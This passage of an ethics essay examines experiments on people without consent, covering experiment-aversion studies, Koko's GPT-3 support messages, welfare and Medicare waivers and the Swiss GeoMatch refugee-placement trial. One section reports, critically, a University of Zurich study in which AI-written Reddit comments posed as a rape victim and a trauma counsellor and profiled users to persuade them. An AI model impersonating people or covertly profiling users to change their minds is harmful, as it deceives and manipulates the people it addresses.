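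Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think the pattern is mostly a statistical artefact. Suppose a caterer offers either a dessert with dairy or one with peanuts, and 30% of guests can't eat dairy while another 30% can't eat peanuts. Each dessert alone would upset 30% of guests, but a random draw between them would upset 60%, even if no guest disliked experiments. A fair test therefore compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like least. Meyer and colleagues had asked each person about only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the worst rating by pairing answers from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment scored 3.48 on average and the worse policy 3.44. They had separate objections to the hospital scenario, for instance that the director seems to withhold a cheap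 measure that might save lives only in the experimental version.

The same three researchers had already reported six studies of their own in *Critical Condition*. Participants who accepted every policy in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes or lack of consent. Those who rejected one of the policies rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People accept a trial of a €5 reward but hate a trial of a fine, because they hate the fine. On this view, Facebook's mistake was to make people's feeds sadder, and doing that to everyone would have been worse.

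Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then adopted the stricter comparison. They asked 1,955 people to rate all three options, so that each person's own worst policy was known. In four of the five scenarios, the experiment still scored lower:

| Scenario | Average rating of each person's worst policy | Average rating of the experiment | Share who objected to the experiment but to neither policy |
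|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Blood pressure drugs in a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

Across the five scenarios, 44% of participants ranked the experiment as the worst option and 37% ranked it as the best. Opinion was split almost evenly, so "people dislike experiments" is too simple a summary.

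Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis published seven more studies in 2023, with participants from several Western countries and small changes of wording. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that they found experiment aversion only in the exact copy of the original study. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that this copy confirmed the original finding, and that the other six studies changed several things at once, including how participants rated the hospitals.

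Some people seem to object to testing two policies against each other even though they would accept either one, but how many depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Officials still act on the fear of such objections. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that when a programme's effects were uncertain, Norwegian government agencies found it easier to roll it out on a large scale than to introduce it gradually and study it.

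The participants in this research rated stories about other people's hospitals and pensions, so none of them depended on the policy they were judging. Simonsohn's rule, drawn from this research, is to survey users beforehand and leave out any policy they would reject on its own. It could still be useful in a refugee camp or a prison, as long as the people there can answer without fear. Before Securus trained a model on inmates' calls, it could have asked them what they thought of the idea.

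### What secrecy hides

Meyer allows secrecy where telling people would spoil the result, and two tests of language models show how much the case for secrecy depends on what the operator hides. Koko runs an online service on which people send one another emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced that OpenAI's GPT-3 had helped write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. A human helper could edit or discard each draft. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote alone, and response times halved. Koko still withdrew the feature within days, and Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped.

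Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without their knowledge. Morris then said that the feature had been opt-in and that everyone knew about it while it was live. But if the first account was right, and the messages comforted people only as long as they did not know where the words came from, then the high ratings were for a service that Koko could offer only by continuing to deceive people.

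The pension letters are different because each employee can read the whole letter, and the company hides only the fact that some colleagues got another one. If the new letter works in the test, it will work just as well when everyone knows about it. Hiding the comparison may protect a result, but the result is often useless for a service that is open about the treatment if the test hid the treatment itself.

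The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit concealed both the experiment and the use of AI from the forum's users. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum of almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model used the earlier posts of the person being answered to guess their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

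The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and that asking for consent would have made the test impossible. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would take legal steps, and the researchers decided not to publish.

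The secrecy was probably necessary, because a comment labelled as coming from an AI model might persuade fewer people, and the researchers wanted to know what a dishonest operator could achieve. That is useful to know, but Meyer's argument does not cover the experiment, because nobody was entitled to fill the forum with AI comments written as if by rape victims. If it would be wrong to do this to all four million members, selecting a sample of them at random does not make it acceptable.

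### Permission to impose a policy on people who can quit

The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the operator could rightly impose either version on everyone. For Facebook that is plausible, partly because users who hate the new feed can close their accounts. The risk of losing users, and the money they bring in, also restrains the company. People who leave may lose contact with distant friends, but most can bear that.

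People who work through online platforms are in a weaker position. The management scholar Hatim Rahman and colleagues (2023) studied freelancers on a large online labour platform that constantly tested changes on them. The freelancers tended to welcome the tests at first as attempts to improve the site, but their attitude soured as the experiments affected their work without notice, consent or a way to opt out. They could leave, but they would lose the ratings and client reviews they had taken years to build up.

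Suppose such a platform hides the ratings of one freelancer in ten for a fortnight, to see whether clients then choose by price. A freelancer who usually earns £600 a week and gets a fifth less work loses £240. The test may be worse for this freelancer than hiding everyone's ratings, because nine competitors out of ten still display theirs. Meyer could defend the test by saying that the platform might be within its rights to hide everyone's ratings, but that defence assumes the test does nothing worse. Random assignment can harm people in a way that neither policy would if it applied to everyone.

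The platform could fix this cheaply by paying the freelancers in the test what they would normally have earned, or by asking for volunteers and rewarding them. It could also announce that it is testing ratings this month without saying who is included. Freelancers are an intermediate case because these remedies, together with the chance to work elsewhere, could make the tests acceptable. For now, many of them probably bear a risk that Meyer meant to exclude by writing "low-risk".

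### The same argument where nobody can quit

The freedom to quit does almost nothing to justify what a prison phone company does to inmates. If Securus may not require every inmate to supply training data as a condition of calling home, it may not require half of them to either. Meyer would accept this, because stopping the practice is one of the options. But it means that where people are captive or dependent, operators need to justify the claim that "we could have done this to everyone", which they tend to treat as obvious.

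The argument is also harder to make when the stakes are high. The pension company may send out the new letter untested because a bad letter does little damage. But if an asylum ministry's new tool might leave the central fact out of a claim, the ministry should not use it on everyone until it knows how often that happens. Since the ministry has no right to roll the tool out yet, it can justify a test only by the need to find out whether a rollout would be acceptable. Drug trials have the same justification, and their researchers normally still have to ask for consent.

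The claim that nobody knows which version is better also means something different when the operator and the subjects want different things. OkCupid could measure which score produced more messages, but its users cared whether the date was any good. If the company trusted its own algorithm, it had some reason to expect that a false score would serve them worse. The Home Office had good evidence that its summaries saved staff time and much weaker evidence about their effect on claimants. To justify a test, the uncertainty must be about what is better for the people in it. The philosopher Douglas MacKay has developed this condition for public policy and calls it policy equipoise.

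Even where both versions are acceptable and nobody knows which is better, a lottery can leave someone with a complaint. Suppose a country could lawfully give refused asylum seekers either 14 or 28 days to appeal, and assigns the deadlines by lot to see how many people miss each one. A woman with 14 days misses hers by a day, while her neighbour files on day 20 and wins. She is no worse off than if everyone had had 14 days, as Meyer would point out, but she can ask why her neighbour had longer, and the only reason is chance. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists this unequal treatment of equal people among six ethical problems that the political scientist Stéphane Baele found in development experiments. This unfairness does not rule out every lottery, but it gives the operator a reason to choose versions whose differences won't be ruinous, and to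 repair the damage if they turn out to be. Here, the country could reopen the appeals of everyone who missed the shorter deadline.

Learning something from a test does little for its subjects unless the operator acts on the result. Meyer says that a company that tests without consent and gets important results, but changes nothing, may have to publish them so that users can decide whether to stay. Publication does less for people who cannot leave. An inmate who learns that a call-monitoring model is usually wrong will still have to use the phone. Operators who test on captive people therefore need to commit beforehand to withdrawing a system that fails.

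Meyer replies that if people are vulnerable, we should worry as much about what an untested policy does to them as about what a test does. A claimant who can't escape a bad tool has more to gain from somebody discovering that it is bad than one who can. This seems right, and it counts heavily against the Home Office's decision to give the summarisation tool to every caseworker at once. Drawing lots to decide which units got it, as suggested earlier, would have been better for claimants even if the department had told them nothing.

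The reply compares a secret test with an untested rollout, but the Home Office could also have run an open test. Patients in a drug trial usually know that they may get the drug or a placebo, but not which. The department could likewise have told every claimant that it was comparing cases with and without AI summaries, and that an AI model might summarise their interview. Both groups would have received the same notice, so any effect on how people spoke would have been about equal in each. The test would have lost little or nothing, and claimants or their lawyers could have asked to check the summary.

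Claimants would still have been unable to refuse, so the department would have needed some ground other than consent for including them. A company has few such grounds, but a government can argue that it routinely makes rules for people who cannot leave, and that its authority to do so does not depend on asking each of them.

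## Whether a government may test on those it governs without asking

In 2017 the Canadian province of Ontario began a basic income pilot, which guaranteed a single person on a low income at least C$16,989 a year. The province enrolled people only with their consent. If it had passed a law granting everyone the same payment, it would have asked nobody, and few people would have thought that wrong. In *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, MacKay and Chakrabarti argue that a government often doesn't need permission to try out a policy that it may impose without permission. That would let a government test an AI system on claimants without pretending that they had agreed.

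### The argument from the right to rule

MacKay and Chakrabarti start from an account of consent by Luke Gelinas, Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller. On this account, the main purpose of consent is to protect autonomy rights, meaning people's authority over their own bodies and lives. A doctor who takes blood from an unwilling adult does wrong even if the test would help the patient, but may take it if the patient agrees. Consent also helps people avoid things that are bad for them, but this is secondary, since people may consent to things that leave them worse off. Research that infringes no autonomy right therefore does not need consent. A hospital may compare two disinfectant soaps without asking its patients, because they have no authority over which soap it uses.

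On this argument, a legitimate government has a right to rule, which means that it may make laws in certain fields and that residents ought to obey them even when they disagree. Residents have the right to take part in decisions by voting, protesting and standing for office, but none of them has a veto, so someone who objects to a sales tax still has to pay it. A government therefore doesn't infringe anyone's autonomy when it sets welfare policy, or when it applies a policy to some people for a while to learn what it does.

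One objection is that governments have this power in order to help residents and may not use it to produce knowledge. MacKay and Chakrabarti reply that governments could then never run a pilot or pay for research, although they often need that knowledge to help anyone. Another objection is that an experiment uses today's residents to benefit future ones, but they reply that a carbon tax does this too. However, a carbon tax spreads the burden widely, while a pilot can place it on a few people. This is one reason the argument also needs MacKay's condition of policy equipoise, which rules out trials that experts agree will leave one group worse off.

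MacKay and Chakrabarti conclude that a government experiment does not need consent if the particular institution that runs or authorises it has the right to rule in that field and collecting the data does not infringe anyone's autonomy rights. A city may choose between two ways of removing lead from old houses, but it must ask the residents before taking blood samples from them.

MacKay and Chakrabarti also accept an exception for experiments that infringe autonomy rights. These may go ahead without consent if asking is impracticable, the infringement is minor, and the research is valuable enough to outweigh it. In 1997 researchers in Pakistan tested a new insecticide against malaria by spraying it in people's homes. Village elders agreed to the trial, but the researchers did not ask each household. The insecticide proved at least as good as existing ones, so the knowledge was valuable, but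 MacKay and Chakrabarti doubt that spraying the inside of someone's house counts as a minor infringement.

### Why the rules should still ask for consent

Gelinas and colleagues thought that even research that infringed no rights could go ahead without consent only where asking would be impracticable, because asking promotes openness and public trust. MacKay and Chakrabarti deny that this condition is morally required, because a government can be open in other ways, such as by publishing the experiment's design.

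MacKay and Chakrabarti think some experiments would wrong nobody even without consent, but they still want regulators to require it wherever practicable. Their case for those experiments assumes that researchers will weigh the risks honestly and treat people fairly. Some won't, and the ability to refuse protects people when the other safeguards fail.

MacKay and Chakrabarti consider it impracticable to ask for consent if asking would cost so much that the study could not go ahead, or if it would spoil the results. Finland made its basic income experiment compulsory because volunteers might have differed from everyone else. The same worry arose in Massachusetts, where in 2011 officials gave 7,500 randomly chosen households on food benefits an extra 30 cents for every dollar they spent on certain fruit and vegetables. Officials sent several notices about the scheme, but months later only 62%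 of the households said they had heard of it. MacKay and Chakrabarti add that officials would have introduced a permanent scheme by notice, so a pilot that asked for consent would have tested something different.

That last reason would excuse almost every pilot, because almost every government policy arrives without consent, and the safeguard they have just restored would hardly ever apply. The problem with volunteers is more serious, but officials can often reduce it by asking for volunteers first and then drawing lots among them. The comparison is then fair, although it shows only how the policy affects people who are willing to take part. How much this matters depends on what officials are testing. Willing and unwilling people may differ a lot in how a cash payment affects their search for work. They probably differ less in how accurately software summarises their interviews, though people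 with the most painful stories may be more likely to refuse.

### People without a vote

MacKay and Chakrabarti assume that many liberal democracies have a right to rule because they make laws through acceptable procedures. This assumption is easiest to accept for people who can take part in those procedures. Most asylum seekers can't vote in the country that decides their claims, and most convicted prisoners in Britain can't vote either.

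People who can't vote are still subject to a government's authority. Tourists and children, for example, have to obey the law. But the argument for experimenting on citizens over their objections relies on their having had a say in who governs them. Asylum seekers had no such say, and they can't refuse the experiment either.

MacKay later suggested that an agency planning an experiment should tell the residents it will affect, hear their concerns and respond, without giving them a veto. American agencies do much the same when they take public comments on proposed regulations. MacKay bases this duty on democratic rights, which might seem to favour citizens, but also gives the practical reason that people in an experiment may spot risks its designers missed. That is at least as true of asylum seekers as of citizens. Under this standard, the Home Office could have used its summarisation tool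 without asking claimants for permission, but it would have had to tell them.

The argument also does little to justify trials by aid agencies, which do not govern the refugees they feed. MacKay holds that non-governmental organisations have no right to rule, so they may need consent for the intervention itself as well as for collecting data. A host government could authorise a trial in its camps, but it would then owe the refugees the same notice and hearing.

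### Agencies and their suppliers

Government bodies have different powers. MacKay and Chakrabarti suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a body that could not adopt a policy probably may not test it either, unless a body that could adopt it has authorised the test. For example, the US Congress might authorise a trial of changes to a health law that the health department could not try on its own.

If a summarisation tool changes which parts of an interview an official notices, the ministry needs authority to use it under the laws on asylum procedure. Such a tool is closer to a change in how the state hears claims than to office software, which ministries choose without asking the legislature. If the barristers whom Open Rights Group hired are right that parts of the Home Office's practice are unlawful, the department can't rely on its right to rule, because a ministry has no right to exceed the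 powers the law gives it.

A supplier can act on some of the government's authority. MacKay and Chakrabarti count a trial that a contractor runs with official permission as a government experiment. But the supplier may use that authority only for public purposes. Securus may therefore monitor calls on a prison's behalf, but when it builds a product for other customers, it acts as a private company and needs consent. Some uses serve both purposes, since a better model may also help the prison. To decide whether such a use needs consent, we can ask whether the prison would still have good reason to require it if the company earned nothing from it.

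### Training on claimants' records

The condition about data seems easy for an AI system to meet. In the Massachusetts pilot, officials could see what people bought because they already held the benefit card records. A ministry likewise already holds its interview transcripts, and a tool that summarises them for the official deciding the claim uses them for the purpose people gave them for.

Training a model on the transcripts is different because, as with the prison calls, a right to record something for one purpose is not a right to use it for another. An asylum seeker may describe torture, or reveal a sexual orientation that is a crime at home, because the claim for protection depends on it. MacKay and Chakrabarti discuss only whether collecting data infringes autonomy rights, but their condition ought to cover later uses too.

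*Reflections on the ethics of social experimentation* (Humphreys, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of autonomy that an experiment can reduce: control over whether to take part, over how to behave during it, and over what others make from one's actions. Humphreys, a political scientist, calls the last "product autonomy" and has research findings in mind, but a trained model is also a product made from what people said and did. Humphreys notes that researchers don't usually need consent to study behaviour in public places, but an asylum interview is private.

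If training on old interviews is an infringement, it might still be a minor one with great social value. Whether the exception applies then depends on whether asking for consent is practicable. For new claimants it plainly is, because officials already meet each of them and leaving out the records of those who refuse would do little harm to the model. For people who left the country ten years ago, asking may be impossible. A ministry could then argue for using their files if it removed identifying details and kept the model for its own use.

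### Researchers who work with governments

Governments often ask academics to design or evaluate their experiments. If an academic would need consent for an experiment but the government would not, whose standard applies?

Humphreys describes the "spheres of ethics" argument, in which the government answers for the policy under the standards that apply to governments, and the researchers answer for the research under their own. For example, an official questioning a suspected war criminal need not stop when the suspect becomes distressed, but an academic interviewing the same person should. Humphreys thinks this division can be more than a way to avoid responsibility, just as a bystander who calls the police has not dodged a duty to intervene. It also wouldn't make sense to require consent from everyone a policy affects. Community groups that want to know whether street lights reduce crime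 can't ask the criminals for consent. That example fits welfare fraud scoring less well, because most of the people the software scores are honest.

This division of responsibility fails if the partner isn't really independent. A ministry that would not have run the trial without the researchers, or that relies on them to tell it what is safe, can't take that responsibility from them. AI makes this more likely, because a ministry may depend on its supplier to explain how the system fails. The division also fails if the partner's own standards are bad. As Humphreys points out, it would otherwise excuse doctors who worked with the Nazi government. Humphreys suggests that professions should agree publicly on which kinds of government are acceptable partners.

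Humphreys also lists substitutes for asking each person beforehand. Subjects could choose someone they trust to hear the full plan and decide for them, which would keep the plan secret from the subjects. Researchers could ask for consent afterwards and discard the data of those who refuse, though this can't undo the experience. They could also describe the experiment to a sample of similar people and infer from the answers whether others would agree. In asylum cases, the best people to ask might be refugees who already have their status, because they understand the interview and have less to fear from answering honestly. If many objected, the ministry would learn of the problem before testing the tool on anyone.

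### What American law did with welfare experiments

American officials have long argued that changing benefits to learn something is ordinary government work. In 1975 Georgia wanted to find out whether small fees would reduce unnecessary use of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Federal law forbade these fees for basic services, but section 1115 of the Social Security Act lets the federal health secretary waive such rules for an experiment likely to promote the programme's aims. Patients would pay $2 for most visits to a doctor and up to $25 towards a hospital stay, and some of them sued.

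In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), a federal judge in Georgia upheld the waiver that let the state charge patients fees, but gave the state 45 days to put the fees before a review board and act on its advice, or the court would stop the project. Georgia had certified that the project involved no human subjects. The federal health department agreed about the fees but wanted a review board to check the accompanying surveys, because the questions might make people feel ashamed. The judge thought it illogical to protect patients from upsetting questions but not from fees that might keep them away from a doctor. The official in charge of the federal rules had described a human subject as someone "deliberately and personally imposed upon", and the judge held that the fees imposed on patients in this way. The judge did not order the state to obtain consent, because the board first had to decide whether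 the fees put anyone at risk.

Seven years later the department, by then called HHS, removed the need for board review from most studies of public benefits that it ran or approved (*Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects*, 1983). Its two main reasons were that a board would only duplicate the work of state and federal officials, who already examined these projects, and that programme officials understood benefits, while board members were experts in medical and behavioural research.

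HHS received about 50 comments, mostly from groups representing benefit recipients, and most opposed the change. A presidential commission on research ethics suggested a compromise, under which boards would still review any project that reduced someone's benefits. HHS refused because many, "if not most", of the projects could count as reducing benefits in some way. That was a good argument for adopting the compromise, since it meant that many people could lose benefits.

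MacKay and Chakrabarti share HHS's premise that governments are entitled to choose between benefit policies. They would sometimes do without the individual's consent, but they expect ethics committees to keep reviewing experiments, and they want overlapping safeguards because officials make mistakes. HHS, by contrast, removed committee review as unnecessary and left the decision to programme officials. Its point about expertise is weaker for AI, because officials know more than a review board about the level of a benefit but may know little about how a language model goes wrong.

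The department kept one protection. As a condition of its funding, now at 42 U.S.C. 3515b, Congress had barred it from paying for experiments without participants' written consent if they endanger participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being. The 1983 rule therefore requires written consent if the health secretary finds such a danger in a project that no board has reviewed.

The exemption is now at 45 CFR 46.104(d)(5). It covers projects designed to "study, evaluate, improve, or otherwise examine" public benefit or service programmes, according to the Social Security Administration's copy of the text. The agency must put each project on a public list before the research begins, as East Tennessee State University explains in *exempt category 5 for researchers*. This is a form of notice, but few claimants will know the list exists. Older guidance from HHS ruled out projects that involve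 significant intrusions on privacy. If officials still follow it, a tool that reads psychiatric files might not qualify for the exemption.

In 1992 California used the waiver power to cut welfare payments to families with children. The state called the cut a five-year experiment in encouraging people to work. It covered about 826,000 families, apart from a comparison group of 5,000 that stayed on the old terms. Researchers would compare those 5,000 with 10,000 of the families whose payments had fallen. They had no plans to study most of the other 800,000 or so. Some of those families had parents who were too disabled to work, and in others only the children received benefits, so the incentive could not affect them. The state expected the cut to save $420 million a year.

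Recipients sued, partly on the ground that the cut endangered them and so required their written consent. In *Beno v. Shalala* (1994) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the main waiver on a different ground, that HHS had approved the experiment without any sign of having considered the harm it might do. HHS made its last edits to the terms on the day it received the recipients' detailed objections, and a month after approving the plan it wrote that it had carefully reviewed them. The judges reasoned that because HHS had justified the 1983 exemption by promising that its officials would examine the ethics of these projects, the officials had to do so. One judge dissented, arguing that the secretary had enough material to reach a decision and that courts should not second-guess it.

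The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a benefit cut can be a "danger" that requires written consent. The case did lead HHS to later approve an amended experiment that exempted people who could not reasonably be expected to work, such as disabled parents. No one had asked the families for consent, but some were better off because the court had made officials read their objections.

From 1990 to mid-1993, HHS did not turn down a single state that applied to run such a project. The waivers still produced evidence. Rosewater, an HHS official at the time, wrote that the department approved welfare waivers in 43 states between January 1993 and August 1996, and in most cases required the states to assign families at random to a comparison group. An exemption that makes experiments easier can lead to better evidence about welfare policy if someone insists on a good design.

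### WISeR: AI and prior authorisation in Medicare

The same legal route is open for tests of AI in health insurance. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, began testing AI in prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. The test, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the design announced in 2025, technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that Medicare suspects doctors of overusing, such as keyhole surgery for arthritis of the knee. A clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies receive a share of the money saved.

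The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs Medicare, itself approved the test. It relied on section 1115A of the Social Security Act, through which Congress authorised it in 2010 to test new ways of paying for and delivering care. On MacKay and Chakrabarti's account, the case for testing without consent is fairly strong here, because most of the patients can vote and an elected legislature gave the agency its power to experiment. Asking for consent would also bias the results, because the doctors and patients with the weakest cases for treatment would be the first to decline. The case is weaker in that the authorisation is so general. Congress agreed that CMS could test payment methods, but did not specifically agree to pay companies more when patients get less care.

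Patients in traditional Medicare who want one of these treatments in those states can't opt out. Their doctor can skip the request, but Medicare then reviews the claim before it pays. Patients could switch to a private Medicare Advantage plan, but those plans already use prior authorisation widely. They can appeal against a refusal, though this is most useful to people well enough to pursue it. Medicare is entitled to see medical records when it decides whether to pay, so the review probably infringes no autonomy right. A company that used the records to train a product for other insurers would need to ask patients.

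The safeguards from the welfare cases are weaker for WISeR. The exemption from board review expressly covers waivers under section 1115A, as ETSU notes. Section 1115A also bars courts from reviewing which models CMS chooses to test and on what terms, so patients who brought a suit like the one in California would face an obstacle that the welfare recipients did not. The rule requiring written consent where there is danger might still help them, if it applies to WISeR's funding.

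No evaluation of how WISeR has affected patients' health seems to have been published yet. Early spending figures could not show such effects. If a company refuses 100 operations that would have cost $10,000 each, Medicare saves $1 million whether five of those patients needed the operation or 40 did. Telling these cases apart requires following the patients long enough to see who got worse, or having doctors whom the company does not pay review their files.

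## When a trial is fair to both groups: the Swiss refugee placement experiment

A government may be entitled to test a policy without people's consent and still treat one of the groups in the test unfairly. In the summer of 2010, New York City ran a randomised controlled trial (RCT) with 415 households at risk of losing their homes, to find out whether its prevention programme, Homebase, kept people out of shelters. The city gave 208 of them help such as money for rent arrears and legal referrals, and turned the other 207 away. Critics objected that the city already had evidence that the help worked, as MacKay (2018) recounts in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*. The city asked for consent, but households that refused could not get Homebase while the trial was enrolling people.

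From 2020 to 2023 the Swiss government used a lottery among refugees to test an algorithm that chose where in the country they would live. It did not ask for their consent, but it treated its control group more fairly than New York did.

### Clinical equipoise and policy equipoise

Under the rule that the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman named clinical equipoise in 1987, a trial may compare a new treatment with the standard one only if medical experts honestly disagree about which is better. Doctors have a duty to do the best for each patient, and random assignment ignores what is best for each patient. But if the profession doesn't know which treatment is better, neither group gets a treatment its doctors should have known was worse. If the experts come to agree while the trial is running, the doctors must stop it and give everyone the better treatment.

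MacKay, in *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, writes that equipoise can hold when 70% of the experts favour one option, or when all of them are 60% confident in it. If equipoise required an even split, few trials could start, and fewer could finish because early results would keep shifting the experts' opinion.

Officials and social scientists are not their subjects' doctors, so MacKay bases a similar rule on what governments owe their residents, such as health care, schooling and safety. For each of these, the "best proven attainable" policy is the one that the evidence shows to be most effective, among those that respect people's rights and that the government could sustain if it raised and spent its money justly. Policy equipoise means that a government may run or authorise a trial of such policies only if each group's policy is either in equipoise with the best proven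 attainable one or known to be better. A government that has cut a benefit below what people are owed therefore can't make a trial fair by comparing two versions of the cut, even if it is unsure which is better.

In 2018 MacKay required policy equipoise, except in some cases where people are already getting less than they are owed. MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, treats equipoise as one of several ways to justify a lottery. If a policy is known to be better but there is not enough for everyone, the government may draw lots among people with equally strong claims. Mexico did this from 1998 with cash grants for poor mothers, which went to 314 communities first and another 181 about two years later. New York could make a similar defence, since it had never had enough money to help every eligible household. MacKay also makes an exception for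 agencies that lack the power to introduce the best policy. They may compare two lesser policies if experts are unsure whether either is better or worse than what people already get.

Picchio argues in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics* that the clinical rule is hard to apply in that field and that MacKay's version avoids the difficulties.

### Placing refugees by lot and by algorithm

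Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons roughly by population. Of every 1,000, Zurich takes about 179 and Appenzell Innerrhoden two. Another rule spreads several nationalities across the cantons in the same proportions. Within these quotas, the State Secretariat for Migration (SEM) assigns people to cantons based on their files, without meeting them. It considers close family ties and medical needs but not other preferences, so for many refugees the assignment is close to random. They can rarely move afterwards.

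The algorithm, GeoMatch, comes from the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. For each canton, a model trained on data about earlier refugees predicts what share of the next three years a newcomer would spend in work there. It uses the newcomer's age, sex, marital status, household size, nationality, native language and date of arrival from the official register. The register has no data on education, past jobs or knowledge of a Swiss language. The software then recommends a canton for each household to maximize total employment within the quotas.

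Suppose Amir and Leyla need somewhere to live, and Geneva and Zurich have one place each. GeoMatch predicts that Amir will work in 30% of months if he lives in Geneva and 10% if he lives in Zurich. For Leyla, it predicts 25% in Geneva and 15% in Zurich. They average 22.5% if Amir goes to Geneva and Leyla to Zurich, and 17.5% the other way round, so a coin toss would give 20% in expectation. GeoMatch therefore sends Leyla to Zurich, although she too would do better in Geneva. She can expect to work in 15% of months under the algorithm and 20% under a coin toss.

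*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the SEM's trial of GeoMatch. From January 2020 to June 2023, whenever a placement officer entered an eligible household into the system, the computer randomly assigned it to one of two groups. Half the households got GeoMatch's recommendation. For the other half, the system recommended a canton drawn at random from the places available, to approximate the usual procedure. Officers saw one recommended canton on the same screen in either case and overruled it only about 3% of the time. Neither officers nor refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation. The main analysis covers 2,000 households, 1,001 in the GeoMatch group and 999 in the control group. More than half of the adults came from Afghanistan and a quarter from Turkey, and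 84% were men.

The researchers also split the quotas into two identical sets, one for each group. If both groups had shared the same places, GeoMatch could have assigned its households to the best ones and left the control group with the rest. With separate quotas, each canton received almost the same share of both groups, so any gain had to come from which households GeoMatch sent to each canton. The split also meant that no household in the control group lost a place to one placed by GeoMatch.

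### What the trial found

| Outcome | Control group | Gain from GeoMatch, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| The same, for households placed in 2022 and 2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| An adult in the household had a job in month 36 | 47.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |
| An adult kept one job for at least six months | 40.2% | 5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |
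| An adult worked at some point in the three years | 60.9% | 2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. A gain of 2.2 points over 36 months is about 0.8 months of extra work for each adult. The interval runs from half a day to about seven weeks, so it only just excludes zero. When the researchers counted individual adults instead of households, the estimate was 1.95 points and the interval included zero.

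The groups differed little in the first year, but by month 36 the GeoMatch group was 5.2 points ahead. At that rate, about 50 more of the 999 control households would have had a working adult if GeoMatch had placed them, though the true number could be as low as 11 or as high as 92. The researchers had not specified this measure in their analysis plan, but the result fits the finding that the GeoMatch group was more likely to keep a job and to have an open-ended contract.

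The trial began two months before Switzerland closed its shops and restaurants because of Covid-19. Refugees there often find their first jobs in restaurants, hotels and cleaning, and the models had learned where people found work before the pandemic. The effect on months worked was indistinguishable from zero for households placed in 2020 and 2021, and 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The SEM retrained the models about every three months, but retraining could not help much because the models learned from three-year employment records, which would not fully reflect the pandemic until years later.

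Bansak and colleagues had warned in their plan that the pandemic might weaken the tool, but they had not specified this comparison between years. The difference between the two periods is statistically significant by the usual test with their adjustments, but narrowly misses significance without them. The pandemic may also have delayed the benefit more than it eliminated it. In month 36, the gap between the groups was 5.2 points for all households and 5.5 points for the later ones, so the gap for the earlier households must have been nearly five points by then.

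### The backtests and the value of a control group

Before the trial, the evidence for GeoMatch came from backtests, which run an algorithm on past cases to estimate what would have happened if officials had followed it. In 2018, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues reported employment gains of roughly 40 to 70% in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. Under the algorithm's placements, the predicted employment rate after 90 days rose from 34% to 48% for refugees who arrived in the United States in one quarter of 2016. For people who arrived in Switzerland in 2013, predicted employment in the third year rose from 15% to 26%.

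The closest comparable figure from the trial is a gain of 4.6 percentage points on 44.8% for individual adults in month 36, a rise of about 10% against the predicted 73%. Much of that gap arises because far more people had jobs in the trial's control group than in the backtest's baseline. In percentage points, the trial delivered a little under half of the predicted gain. The backtest had let the algorithm send more people of one nationality to the cantons where they did best, which the quotas forbade. It had also placed a whole year's arrivals at once, while the SEM had to place each household without knowing who would come next. The trial's models also had less information about each person than the backtest's.

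A backtest also can't show how a refugee sent to Bern would have done in Geneva. It uses the model's prediction for Geneva instead, so it can't show when a change such as a pandemic has made those predictions wrong. In the trial, employers' reports showed who was working.

The control group also prevented a much larger error. If the SEM had given GeoMatch to everyone in 2020 and compared the results with those of earlier refugees, it could have announced that the algorithm had tripled employment. About 49% of the adults in the GeoMatch group had jobs in month 36, against 15% of the 2013 arrivals at a similar stage. But about 45% of the control group also had jobs, so nearly all of the improvement had some other cause. The earlier refugees differed from the later ones, but few officials would have withheld such a good result for that reason. The Home Office's rollout figures have the same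 problem.

### Whether anyone knew that GeoMatch was better

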